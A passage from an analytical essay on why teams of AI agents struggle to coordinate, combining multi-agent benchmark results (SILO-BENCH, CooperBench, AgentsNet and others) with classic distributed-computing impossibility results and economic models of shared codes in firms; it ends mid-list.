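| 100 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 7.4 |

Throughput peaks when N is the square root of (1 − a)/b, or about 44. Beyond that point, each new worker takes more time from the others than it contributes, and 200 workers get slightly less done than ten workers do. If b were zero, throughput would never fall, but queuing would still keep it below 1/a, or about 33.

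Suppose b is made up of the time spent delivering and reading updates, in the same proportion as for the 100 agents above. Instant delivery would move the peak by less than a hundredth of a worker. Halving the reading time would roughly halve b and move the peak to 62 workers, who would do 16.4 times the work of one. A team can also save much of this time by not keeping every pair of workers up to date, as in Bolton and Dewatripont's pyramids.

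### Agents that have the data but not the answer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, tested how well language-model agents combine information that they hold separately. In each of 1,620 experiments, they divided some data equally among 2 to 100 agents, all of which then had to give the correct answer for the whole. They grouped 30 tasks into three levels by how much communication each needs:

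- **Collecting:** agents combine separate results, for example to find the largest number.
- **Passing along:** each agent depends mainly on its neighbours, as when computing a running total.
- **Mixing:** any agent may need data from any other, as when sorting a list.

The agents could communicate for up to 100 rounds by direct message, broadcast or shared file. The researchers used three open models from 2025. On average, 36.9% of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents' answers were correct, compared with 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B. DeepSeek's score fell from 61.2% in pairs to 18.1% in teams of 100.

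Larger teams also had more data to deal with, because each agent's share stayed about the same size. To separate the effect of more data from that of more agents, the researchers gave one GPT-OSS-120B agent all the data and calculated the percentage drop from its success rate to a team's. On collecting tasks, for example, the single agent scored 96.7% and a pair scored 82.0%, a relative loss of 15%.

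| Agents | Loss on collecting | Loss on passing along | Loss on mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 49% |
| 10 | 33% | 70% | 85% |
| 50 | 46% | 80% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 62% | 100% |

The exact losses are uncertain because the pairs in this comparison average about 62% success across the three levels, while the paper's overall results report 34.4% for pairs of GPT-OSS-120B agents. If the lower figure is right, small teams lost much more than the table shows. Success falls steeply with team size in both sets of results.

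The researchers also classified what went wrong in a sample of runs.

| Failure | Share of runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Premature submission | 37.2% | An agent answered after hearing from 28 of 100 agents |
| No consensus | 29.9% | A team of 100 submitted 12 different answers |
| Computation error | 28.6% | An agent with all the data answered 619 instead of 620 |

These percentages are shares of all classified runs, about half of which succeeded. One run can have several failures. In 67 runs, for example, some agents submitted too early and the team also failed to agree.

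More bandwidth would have prevented few of these failures, because the agents mostly had trouble judging when they had heard enough and combining what they had heard. The agent that stopped after 28 replies could have reached the other 72 agents, and the agent that answered 619 had received everything it needed. The agents also rarely filled their context windows. In an earlier version of the paper with detailed appendices, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that DeepSeek agents used 7.5% of their 128,000-token windows on average, and agents running on the other two models used less than 3%.

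Choosing a central reader didn't reliably solve this. In some runs, one agent came to receive more than 1.5 times the average number of messages, and the researchers called it a leader. On mixing tasks, no run with a leader succeeded, compared with 33.3% of runs without one. The researchers think the leaders had too much data to process. That is plausible, but leaders may also have emerged more often in runs that were already harder.

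Some extra communication did help. When DeepSeek agents discussed their strategy for a round before exchanging data, their scores rose from 39.9% to 47.2% on passing-along tasks and from 11.5% to 17.8% on mixing tasks. Each set-up ran only once, so part of these gains may be noise. Any real gain came from a better plan for using the same channels.

### What a team costs on a fixed budget

A team also spends effort on coordination that a single agent could spend on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team on the same total token budget. The latest version covers 260 combinations of model, task and team design. The nine models, all from 2025, include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

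| Arrangement | Who communicates | Turns per task | Extra turns | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 7.2 | None | 46.6% |
| Independent | Nobody; the system joins the agents' outputs | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | Every agent with every other | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralized | A lead with each worker | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | A lead with each worker, and some workers with each other | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

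A turn is one step of reasoning and the response to it. Every arrangement had about 4,800 tokens per task, which allowed a single agent about 670 tokens per turn and a hybrid team only about 110.

Communication helped, since the teams without it did worst. But hybrid teams, which had the most ways to communicate, used 60% more turns than centralized teams and did no better.

The results behind these averages varied widely by task. On financial analysis, centralized teams scored 80.8% higher than single agents, in relative terms. One agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings or looked at operations, and the lead then combined their findings. On a crafting task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A centralized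 team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting.

Kim and colleagues also find that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software, single agents averaged 52.2%, and all four kinds of team did slightly or moderately worse. The threshold is only a rough guide, because the estimated drop in the benefit of extra agents was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that accounted for the small number of benchmarks (six).

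The fixed token budget makes the comparison fair, but it also puts teams at a disadvantage that some users would pay to remove. Someone who needs an answer quickly, or whose work far exceeds one context window, may prefer a team that uses several times as many tokens.

### Reports that pass through several layers

If one reader can't take in every report, a team needs layers, and each layer can lose information. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, work out when this loss outweighs the benefit of having more agents. A reader with a window of W tokens can take N reports of m tokens only if

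N × m ≤ W

A million-token window can hold 1,000 reports of 1,000 tokens, or 100 reports of 10,000 tokens. Longer reports preserve more of the sender's information, but fewer fit.

In the simplest version of the theory, each agent at the bottom answers a yes-or-no question and is right slightly more often than chance. An agent in the next layer reads three answers and reports the majority answer, an agent above it reads three of those reports, and so on. Readers sometimes mistake an answer for its opposite. Suppose the agents at the bottom are right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently.

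| Accuracy | 5% of answers misread | 20% of answers misread |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom layer | 60% | 60% |
| After one vote | 63% | 59% |
| After two votes | 68% | 58% |
| After three votes | 73% | 57% |

When agents vote in groups of three and misread fewer than one answer in six, each layer amplifies a weak signal until accuracy levels off well above chance. If they misread more than that, each added layer of agents brings the result closer to a coin toss. Agents built on the same model often make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of voting. If all three agents are always wrong together, the majority is no more accurate than any one of them.

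Message length can be a constraint here, since a team that misreads too many short reports might do better with longer ones. But the reader's context window limits the length of those reports, rather than the bandwidth between agents. Only simulations built on the theory's own assumptions have confirmed the turning point, and real reports carry much more than a single vote. The theory is therefore better at explaining how layers can fail than at predicting when they will.

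### Longer windows and better models

Longer context windows would help. A million-token window lets 100 agents read every message for ten rounds, and a ten-million-token window would let 1,000 agents do the same. Liu and colleagues point out that if the window had no limit, one central reader would do at least as well as any hierarchy, because no intermediate layer would lose information.

But the 1,000 agents would still have to process 999 million tokens per round, about 100 times as many as the 100 agents. Each token also takes more computation in a longer window, because a standard transformer compares it with all the earlier ones. Filling a window ten times as long takes about 100 times as many comparisons. Agents could exchange their caches instead of text, so that the receiver wouldn't have to process each message again. However, the cached tokens would still take up space in the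 receiver's window, and the receiver would have to compare every new token with them.

A model may also use a long window badly. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the single GPT-OSS-120B agent scored 96.7% on collecting tasks when it held two agents' data, but only 20% when it held the data of 100. According to the appendices to the earlier version, each agent's data averaged 312 tokens, so the data of 100 agents took up about 31,000 tokens, a quarter of the single agent's window, and a longer window wouldn't have helped.

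A better model might have helped. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded more than four times as often as Qwen3-Next-80B with the same channels and tasks. Accuracy also varied widely by model in the Anthropic groups described earlier, whose members each held different facts. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than those Zhang, Kim and their colleagues tested, so they can probably work in larger teams before performance falls.

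Better models also make single agents stronger, which can reduce the need for a team. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Decentralized teams of the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size. This compares only two models, but it gives reason to doubt that the best team size will simply grow as models improve.

Unlike firms, AI developers can also copy the expert, as in Patel's imagined company. If one expert can serve 50 workers, 1,000 workers need 20 copies. This works well if the workers' questions are unrelated. If each answer affects what the other workers should do, the copies also have to keep track of each other's answers. The 1,000 workers pass up 200 questions per period, so each copy answers ten and would have to read the other 190 answers. Even if reading an answer took a tenth as long as giving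 one, reading them all would take 1.9 periods. The copies would have to divide up the subject so that each needed to read only a few of the others' answers.

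## Why fast messages do not guarantee agreement

Agents that have read everything they need may still fail to agree on one decision. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, and several theorems show that under certain conditions, no exchange of messages can guarantee agreement. Those conditions concern whether messages can get lost, how unpredictable the delays are, and whether some agents crash or lie. The theorems hold however large or fast the messages are.

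### Two generals and a messenger

In a problem that the computer scientist Jim Gray described in 1978, two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger.

General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A can't see that it arrived, so A won't attack without a confirmation from B. B sends one but doesn't know whether it got through, so B can't be sure that A will attack. B therefore needs A to confirm receiving it, and A then doesn't know whether that message got through.

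Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove that two generals whose messages may get lost can't guarantee a coordinated attack, however many messages they exchange. Suppose some plan did work. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, the other general must attack even if that message gets lost, so the plan would also work without it. Removing messages one by one leads to a plan with no messages, in which one general attacks without having heard of the plan.

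A messenger who crossed the valley in a microsecond wouldn't help. The generals could exchange billions of confirmations before dawn, but the argument would still apply to the last one.

### Why common knowledge is hard to reach

The generals lack common knowledge of the attack. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge. B learns of the plan from the first message, and A learns from the reply that B knows about it. Common knowledge requires all the levels at once. Halpern and Moses show that, over a channel that may lose messages, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would have done so without any messages. For example, the time can become common knowledge without messages if everyone can see the same clock.

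The extra levels of knowing what others know can affect what people do. Suppose Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own, so both know that at least one of them is muddy. Their father keeps asking whether either can prove that they are muddy themselves, and both keep answering no. If he first announces to both of them that at least one is muddy, they still answer no the first time. But then Alice reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both answer yes the second time. If their father had instead told each of them privately, in the same words, they would have kept answering no.

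Agents may fail to reach common knowledge even if their channel never loses a message. Suppose every message arrives either immediately or after exactly one second. The sender has to wait a second to be sure that the receiver has the message. The receiver can't tell how long the message took, so it has to wait a second after receiving it to know that the sender is sure. Each further level of knowledge about what the other agent knows takes another second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the agents never reach it. If every message took exactly one second, they would have common knowledge after one second. A slower channel with a predictable delay can therefore allow common knowledge when a faster, unpredictable one can't.

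Halpern and Moses conclude that practical systems never gain common knowledge in the strict sense. Most systems don't need it, because their parts don't have to act at exactly the same instant. If every agent is sure to receive a broadcast within, say, 50 milliseconds of the others, and they all know this, they can act within 50 milliseconds of each other. A better network helps here by shortening that window.

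### When a hundred messages achieve nothing

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that getting very close to common knowledge may not be enough for agents to coordinate. In a simplified version with made-up payoffs, two agents each choose to act or stay put. An opportunity arises less than half the time, and when it does, each agent gains 1 if both act. An agent that acts alone, or when there is no opportunity, loses 2. Staying put earns 0.

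Only agent 1 sees whether there is an opportunity. If there is, its computer emails agent 2, whose computer automatically confirms. The first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on, until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, so the computers send 100 messages on average. Each agent then sees how many its own computer sent.

An agent 2 that has received nothing stays put, because there is probably no opportunity. Now suppose that agent 1's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message got lost, with a chance of 1%, or it arrived and the reply got lost, with a chance of 0.99%. So there is a 50.25% chance that agent 2 has heard nothing and will stay put. By acting, agent 1 could expect at best

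0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2 = −0.51

so it stays put too. That makes it unwise for agent 2 to act after sending one confirmation that got no answer, and the same reasoning then applies to agent 1 after two messages. It carries on up the chain, so even after 100 messages both agents stay put, as if nobody had told agent 2 anything.

A more reliable link doesn't change this. Even if only one message in a billion gets lost, an agent waiting for a reply still thinks it slightly more likely that its own message was lost than that the reply was. The agents can coordinate if they send fewer messages. If agent 1's computer sends one email and agent 2's never replies, agent 2 can act whenever the email arrives. With a 1% chance of loss, agent 1 expects 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97 from acting, so it acts too.

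*Faulty Communication*, a later paper on the game, finds that the result still holds with more realistic timing and more than two players. But it applies to players who follow this reasoning all the way, which people rarely do. Someone who thinks only a few steps ahead would probably act after several confirmations.

### Agents that crash

Agreement isn't certain even if every message eventually arrives. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1982) considers agents that each start with a 0 or a 1 and must all settle on the same value. Messages and agents can be arbitrarily slow, one agent may crash, and the agents follow fixed rules without randomness. Under these assumptions, every protocol that never produces conflicting decisions can run forever without reaching a decision.

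To the other agents, a crashed agent looks the same as a slow one. They may wait forever if they wait for it, but if they go ahead without it, it may turn out to have been working all along. The proof shows that some starting positions leave both outcomes open, and that from any undecided position, some order of message deliveries leads to another undecided one. An unlucky enough series of delays can therefore keep the agents from ever deciding.

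When a team's file owner on the OpenAI message board stopped answering, the team couldn't tell whether the owner had crashed or was only slow. More bandwidth wouldn't have helped them find out, but a firm limit on how long messages and agents can take would have.

### Agents that lie

An agent may also send conflicting messages to different agents. Engineers call such faults Byzantine, after an example about generals in the Byzantine army. Pease, Shostak and Lamport found in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that a group without digital signatures needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when f of them are faulty, so a group with one faulty member needs at least four members in total.

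Lecture notes from Imperial College London show why three participants can't guarantee agreement when one is a traitor. A commander orders two lieutenants to attack or retreat, and each lieutenant tells the other what the order was. Loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey. The notes cover two cases, each with one traitor.

| Traitor | Lieutenant 1 hears from the commander | Lieutenant 1 hears from Lieutenant 2 | What Lieutenant 1 must do |
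|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | "Attack" | "He told me to retreat" | Attack, because the commander is loyal |
| Commander | "Attack" | "He told me to retreat" | The same as Lieutenant 2 |

Lieutenant 1 hears the same thing in both cases, so he has to attack in both. In the second case, Lieutenant 2 is also loyal, but the commander told him to retreat and Lieutenant 1 reports an order to attack. By the same reasoning with the orders swapped, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat. One loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats, and they wouldn't learn who was lying even if the messages were repeated a million times.

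Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem if the lieutenants all tell each other what order they received and follow the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still gets the true order from both the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, so the true order has the majority. If the commander lies, the lieutenants all end up with the same three orders, so they follow the same majority.

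Unforgeable signatures also solve the problem, even for three generals, as Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). A treacherous lieutenant can't fake an order from the commander. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants compare them and take a default action agreed beforehand, such as retreating.

### Near-certainty is usually enough

These theorems rule out guarantees, but most users would accept a very small risk. If a channel loses 1% of messages independently, five copies all get lost with probability

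0.01⁵ = 1 in 10 billion

General A can send five messengers and attack at dawn without waiting for a reply, and B can attack if any of them arrives. Halpern and Moses accept that the generals can succeed with high probability in this way. For agents on a gigabit link, five copies of a 1,000-token message take 160 millionths of a second to send. Extra copies therefore make delivery more reliable with very little delay, as long as the losses are independent. A cut cable would stop all five copies, so sending them by different routes is safer.

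Engineers use timeouts to deal with crashes. In widely used protocols such as Paxos and Raft, a leader proposes each decision, and more than half of the group must accept it. If the others don't hear from the leader before a timeout expires, they replace it. The leader may only have been slow, but the group still can't make two conflicting decisions, because any two majorities share at least one member. A group of five machines can keep working after two crash. If delays keep exceeding the timeouts, the group may stall for a while, which the theorem by Fischer and colleagues allows. On a faster and steadier network, engineers can safely use shorter timeouts, so the group recovers sooner.

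Michael Ben-Or showed in 1983 that agents can also escape from a tie by tossing coins. Even if five agents had to match by pure luck, each tossing a fair coin, they would do so in one round out of 16 on average. A fast channel would let them get through the rounds sooner, and the chance that they had never matched would be about 0.16% after 100 rounds and about one in 400,000 after 200.

The CALM theorem, which Joseph Hellerstein conjectured in 2010 and other researchers later proved, shows that computations can do without agreement exactly when they are monotonic, meaning that new information can add conclusions but never overturn earlier ones. For example, once an agent finds a number above 1,000, no later message can make the statement "some agent holds a number above 1,000" false. Finding the largest number is not monotonic, because an agent that concludes it is 1,000 may then receive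 a message containing 1,001.

Agents searching for security flaws can add what they find to a shared list in any order, without waiting for each other. But before they announce that no flaws remain, they have to know that everyone has finished. If they announce it sooner, they make the same kind of mistake as the Silo-Bench agents that submitted their answers too early.

### Language models that fail easier problems

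The conditions for these impossibility results don't hold in most experiments with language models. Messages arrive in fixed rounds, no agent crashes, and often none lie, yet the agents still fail to agree.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4 to 16 agents could settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer one number over another. Every agent saw all the proposals, and each group had 50 rounds to agree. With no malicious agents, groups running on Qwen3-14B agreed on one of the starting numbers in 67.4% of runs, and groups running on the smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 15.8%. Nearly all the groups that failed ran out of time.

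These were mistakes, because all the groups would have agreed if every agent had announced its number in the first round and switched to the lowest in the second. The success rate of Qwen3-14B groups also fell from 75.4% to 59.1% when their instructions merely warned that there might be traitors.

The success rate collapsed when Berdoz and colleagues added one malicious agent to eight honest ones. The theorem doesn't predict that either, since nine agents should be able to reach agreement even if two of them are malicious. The malicious agent also had to send everyone the same message, so it couldn't send conflicting messages as the treacherous commander does.

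Anand and Pappas found a simple remedy (*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, 2026). They ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, and a varying number of malicious agents that pushed for high or low numbers. Before each honest agent saw the proposals, a filter removed the few highest and few lowest. For example, removing one from each end of 3, 20, 21, 22 and 49 leaves 20, 21 and 22. The table shows how often the honest agents agreed when the filter removed six from each end.

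| Malicious agents | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, and the unfiltered results varied a lot between batches. The filter's advantage is too large and consistent to be due to chance, but a subtler attacker could get past it by proposing numbers in the middle of the range.

Faster messages would give agents time for more rounds, and Anand and Pappas tested whether extra rounds help. Without the filter, groups with two malicious agents agreed in 40% of runs with 10 rounds, 70% with 20 and 20% with 30, which shows no clear trend. Groups with six malicious agents never agreed, however many rounds they had. The theorem permits agreement among those 21 agents, and they reached it within ten rounds when they used the filter, a better rule for using the messages they already had.

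### Late plans and false reports

More capable models have less trouble agreeing on a value. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) gave networks of 4 to 16 agents five classic problems from distributed computing. Agents could message only their neighbours. In one task, all the agents had to choose the same value, 0 or 1. Eight of the ten models tested, all from mid-2025 or earlier, succeeded at least 85% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time.

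The models did much worse on tasks where agents had to make different choices that fitted together. In one, agents had to divide into groups so that no two neighbours were in the same group. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 62% of the time. In some transcripts, teams agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. In others, agents assumed a strategy and never told their neighbours.

Agents also tended to believe whatever their neighbours told them. In one run with o4-mini, four agents had to choose coordinators so that every pair of agents in contact included at least one coordinator. All four were in contact with each other, and three of them had worked this out and agreed on a plan. In the last round, the fourth wrongly announced that the others were connected only through it. Two of the three believed this and changed their answers, although it contradicted what they had already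 learned. The third noticed the contradiction and kept to the plan, but the combined answer was wrong.

The agents also failed to correct information that had gone out of date. Two neighbours running on Gemini 2.5 Pro each told the other that they were about to pair up with someone else. Both arrangements fell through. The channel between the two agents was open the whole time, but neither wrote again, and both ended up without a partner.

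Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only model Grötschla and colleagues tested on larger networks, solved almost nothing with 100 agents. Part of that decline comes from the scoring, which counts a run only if every agent answers correctly. If each agent independently had a 97% chance of answering correctly, 16 agents would all succeed 61% of the time, but 100 agents only 5%.

### Agents that overwrite each other

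Teams of AI agents have similar trouble dividing up programming work. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents sets of 20 small programming jobs. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The researchers assigned the jobs in advance for some teams, while in others the agents discussed who would do what and claimed jobs themselves.

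| | Jobs assigned in advance | Agents claim jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent (median) | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests (median) | 4 | 19 |
| Average wait for the slowest agent (median) | 2.6 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

Teams that organized themselves sent more messages and were typically slower than a single agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, replaced each other's finished work, and started jobs before the parts they depended on existed. Their one advantage was that a fast agent could pick up work that a slow one hadn't reached.

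Distributed computing engineers have long known that such conflicts occur when several machines change the same data. But these conflicts don't demonstrate an impossibility result, and a lock that lets only one agent edit a file at a time would prevent the simultaneous edits. Faster messages would help less, because two agents that pick the same job in the same round can't see each other's choice until afterwards, even if messages arrive instantly.

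### Larger groups and stronger models

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured how the size of group that can agree depends on the model. They gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions at random. They then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it a list of everyone else's opinions and asked which one it wanted to support. Let m be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. The chance that an agent chose the first opinion was roughly

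P = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. In a group that is split 60 to 40, m is 0.2. An agent with a β of 1.5 then joins the majority 65% of the time, and one with a β of 3.75 does so 82% of the time.

A group of N agents agrees quickly only if β is above about half the natural logarithm of N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below that threshold, the time to agree grows exponentially with group size. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so each of these models has a group size beyond which its agents practically never agree.

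| Model | Largest group that readily agrees |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | more than 1,000 |

All the models had the same perfect channel, so the differences between them came from how they used what they read. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test tended to reach agreement in larger groups. If that trend has continued, the models of late 2026 could agree in very large groups, at least on choices this simple.

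De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with the roughly 200 people in an informal human group. That figure is an estimate of how many relationships a person can maintain, and no group of 200 people was given the same task as the agents. The instructions never asked the agents to agree, so the experiment measured how readily models follow a majority. A model that ignored the majority may have been able to coordinate if asked.

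Following the majority is also a poor way to find out what is true. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) studied groups of small open models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) discussing factual claims. Some groups became confident and unanimous about false claims. Changing which agents could talk to each other had little effect on what a group concluded.

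## Shared context and the meaning of messages

Agents can accept the same sentence but understand it differently. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing everyone on board. *Language and the Theory of the Firm* (Crémer, Garicano and Prat, 2006) recounts how the two services had used the word "aircraft" differently. The Air Force counted helicopters as aircraft, but Army pilots didn't. The Army pilots therefore didn't think they were breaching orders by flying there, and the Air Force pilots didn't expect to meet American helicopters. A faster radio wouldn't have changed how either service understood the word.

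Senders keep messages short by leaving out what they expect the receiver to know. If two agents hold the same numbered list of 1,000 plans, one can specify plan 417 to the other in about ten bits, even if the plans fill thousands of pages. If the receiver's list is in a different order, the same ten bits specify the wrong plan, possibly without either agent noticing.

### Private codes for sixteen pictures

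Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, had pairs of students build a code from scratch. Both students in a pair had the same 16 pictures of offices. In each round, one student, the manager, learned which eight to choose and in what order, and had to describe them to the other, the employee. The faster the employee picked out the right eight in order, the more both earned.

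One pair first described a picture in 55 words, covering the three people in it, their clothes and hair, and the charts on their computers. A few rounds later they called it "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling".

After 20 rounds, the researchers merged two pairs into a "firm" with one manager and two employees, one from each pair.

| Stage | Average time to finish |
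|---|---|
| First round | 249 seconds |
| 10th round | 95 seconds |
| 20th round | 48 seconds |
| First round after the merger | 130 seconds |
| Rounds 1 to 5 after the merger | 111 seconds |
| Rounds 6 to 10 after the merger | 61 seconds |

There are about 519 million ways to pick eight of 16 pictures in order, so the manager had to convey only 29 bits. At the 39 bits per second that Coupé and colleagues measured for speech, that would take less than a second. The pairs became five times as fast over 20 rounds on the same channel because they had agreed on names for the pictures.

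The merger slowed both employees. In the first round after it, the newcomers took 146 seconds on average and the managers' old partners took 114, since everyone had to listen while the manager found new descriptions. One pair had named a picture "Uday Rao" after a professor who taught them both, and their new colleague didn't know who that was. Group size doesn't explain the delay, because groups that started with three members were as fast as pairs.

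All 11 merged firms were slower in the five rounds after the merger than in the five before it. They were still about nine seconds slower over the last five rounds, although Crémer and colleagues cite a later experiment in which merged groups eventually caught up. The students also underestimated the slowdown: on average, they predicted that the merged firms would take 69 seconds per round, but the firms took 86. A follow-up, *Code Creation in Endogenous Merger Experiments* (Feiler and Camerer, 2010), found that people judged the difficulty of merging fairly well overall, but those who chose to join a merged group were too optimistic.

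### Codes inside a firm

Crémer and colleagues turn this trade-off into a model. A salesman hears a client's problem and describes it to an engineer in one word. The engineer then has to work out which of the problems covered by that word the client has. The two can learn only K words, and a code divides all the possible problems among them. If word k covers nₖ problems and comes up with probability pₖ, and searching through n problems costs d(n), the expected cost per client is

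p₁ d(n₁) + p₂ d(n₂) + … + p_K d(n_K)

The cheapest code has precise words for common problems and vague words for rare ones.

Suppose two units of a firm face the same three problems, but at different rates. Each unit can learn two words, and searching takes one minute per possible problem.

| Problem | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | 80% | 10% |
| Wrong bill | 10% | 10% |
| Damaged goods | 10% | 80% |

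Each unit does best if it calls its most common problem "usual" and the rest "other". An engineer then needs, on average,

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 minutes

These codes fail when people in different units use them to communicate. If a salesman in unit B sends a client to the engineer in unit A, "usual" means damaged goods to one and late delivery to the other. Only a wrong bill counts as "other" in both units, so the engineer would look for the wrong problem 90% of the time.

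The units could share a code in which "usual" always means late delivery. Unit A would still need 1.2 minutes, but unit B would need 1.9, so the average would rise to 1.55.

In return, the units could help each other. Suppose each engineer can serve one client a day, and each salesman gets no clients on 40% of days, one on 20% and two on 40%. Working separately, the two engineers together serve 1.2 clients a day on average. If an idle engineer can take the other unit's extra client, they serve 1.52. With these numbers, the common code is worthwhile if a minute of searching costs less than about 35% of what a client is worth. The firm could instead keep both codes and pay a translator who knows both.

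In the model, an engineer who talks to both units and can learn only K words does worse with a separate dialect for each unit than with one common code, because the two dialects have to share those K words. Crémer and colleagues admit that this is too strong as a description of real firms, where managers often know more words than their staff.

The trade-off in the example disappears if everyone can learn a third word, because each problem can then have its own name. Language models have far larger vocabularies than any person, and copies of a model start with the same one. This is a good reason to expect agents to have less trouble than firms. But agents also give words specific meanings as they work, such as which file "the parser" refers to or what counts as "finished", and a copy working on something else doesn't learn them.

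### Two copies with half a map each

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can establish such meanings during a conversation. Two agents each saw about half the squares of the same 36-square maze, and together they could see all of it. They had to agree on every move and could communicate in any way they liked for up to 50 turns. For comparison, a single agent received both half-maps.

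Nearly all of the 32 models, which included GPT-5 and other models from 2025, did reliably worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with the same information. Message capacity wasn't the problem, since an agent could describe its entire half-map in its first message. Each square showed one of five symbols, so a half-map held at most 84 bits.

In one run, a Grok 3 agent gave its coordinates as (row, column) without saying so, and its copy used (column, row). The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which read the same in either order, so neither agent noticed. The first agent had also misreported a square. They ruled out an open square and agreed to move onto a wall. Saying which coordinate comes first takes one bit, but without that bit the agents misunderstood a long list of other facts.

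The opening message strongly affected the result. In the table, a score of 1 means the agents reached the goal, and lower scores mean they stopped further from it.

| Who opens | Who replies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | o3 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 |

OpenAI's o3 opened by listing the contents of every square and explaining the coordinates it used, while GPT-4.1 mini just said roughly where it was and suggested a move. When GPT-4.1 mini went first, o3 tended to copy its looser style and planned only a step or two ahead.

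Davidson and colleagues then had o3 write just the opening message before a copy of GPT-4.1 mini took its place. This substantially improved the score, although o3 had seen only half the map and couldn't have worked out the route. The later o3 joined a conversation between the weaker agents, the less it helped.

### Fewer conflicts but no more success

Two programmers need much more shared context than two agents in a maze. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same open-source program. The features are compatible, but the code they need overlaps. Each agent works on its own copy of the program and is told only about its own feature. The agents can message each other at any time, and each message enters the receiver's context at the receiver's next step. At the end, the researchers merge the two sets of changes and test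 both features.

| Model | One agent builds both features | Two agents build one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |

Pairs of agents running on the two strongest models succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks, a little over half the rate of a single agent. A small test on 46 easier tasks suggests that larger teams do worse, with success falling from 68.6% for two agents to 30% for four.

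The agents spent up to 20% of their actions on communication. For four of the five models, communicating significantly reduced how often the two sets of changes conflicted when merged. But it did not significantly change any model's success rate.

Merging software reports a conflict when two agents change the same lines. Agents can avoid these conflicts by telling each other where they will work, but code on different lines can still be incompatible. In the example that opens the paper, two agents change a function that saves images. One adds a step, and the other adds a backup feature elsewhere in the function and promises that the two changes won't conflict. But if the backup code exits the function early, the other agent's step may never run. To prevent that, the agents have to understand how the whole function will work once both have finished.

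Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed runs to find out what had gone wrong:

- **Expectation (42%):** an agent knew what its partner was doing but worked as if the partner's code wouldn't exist.
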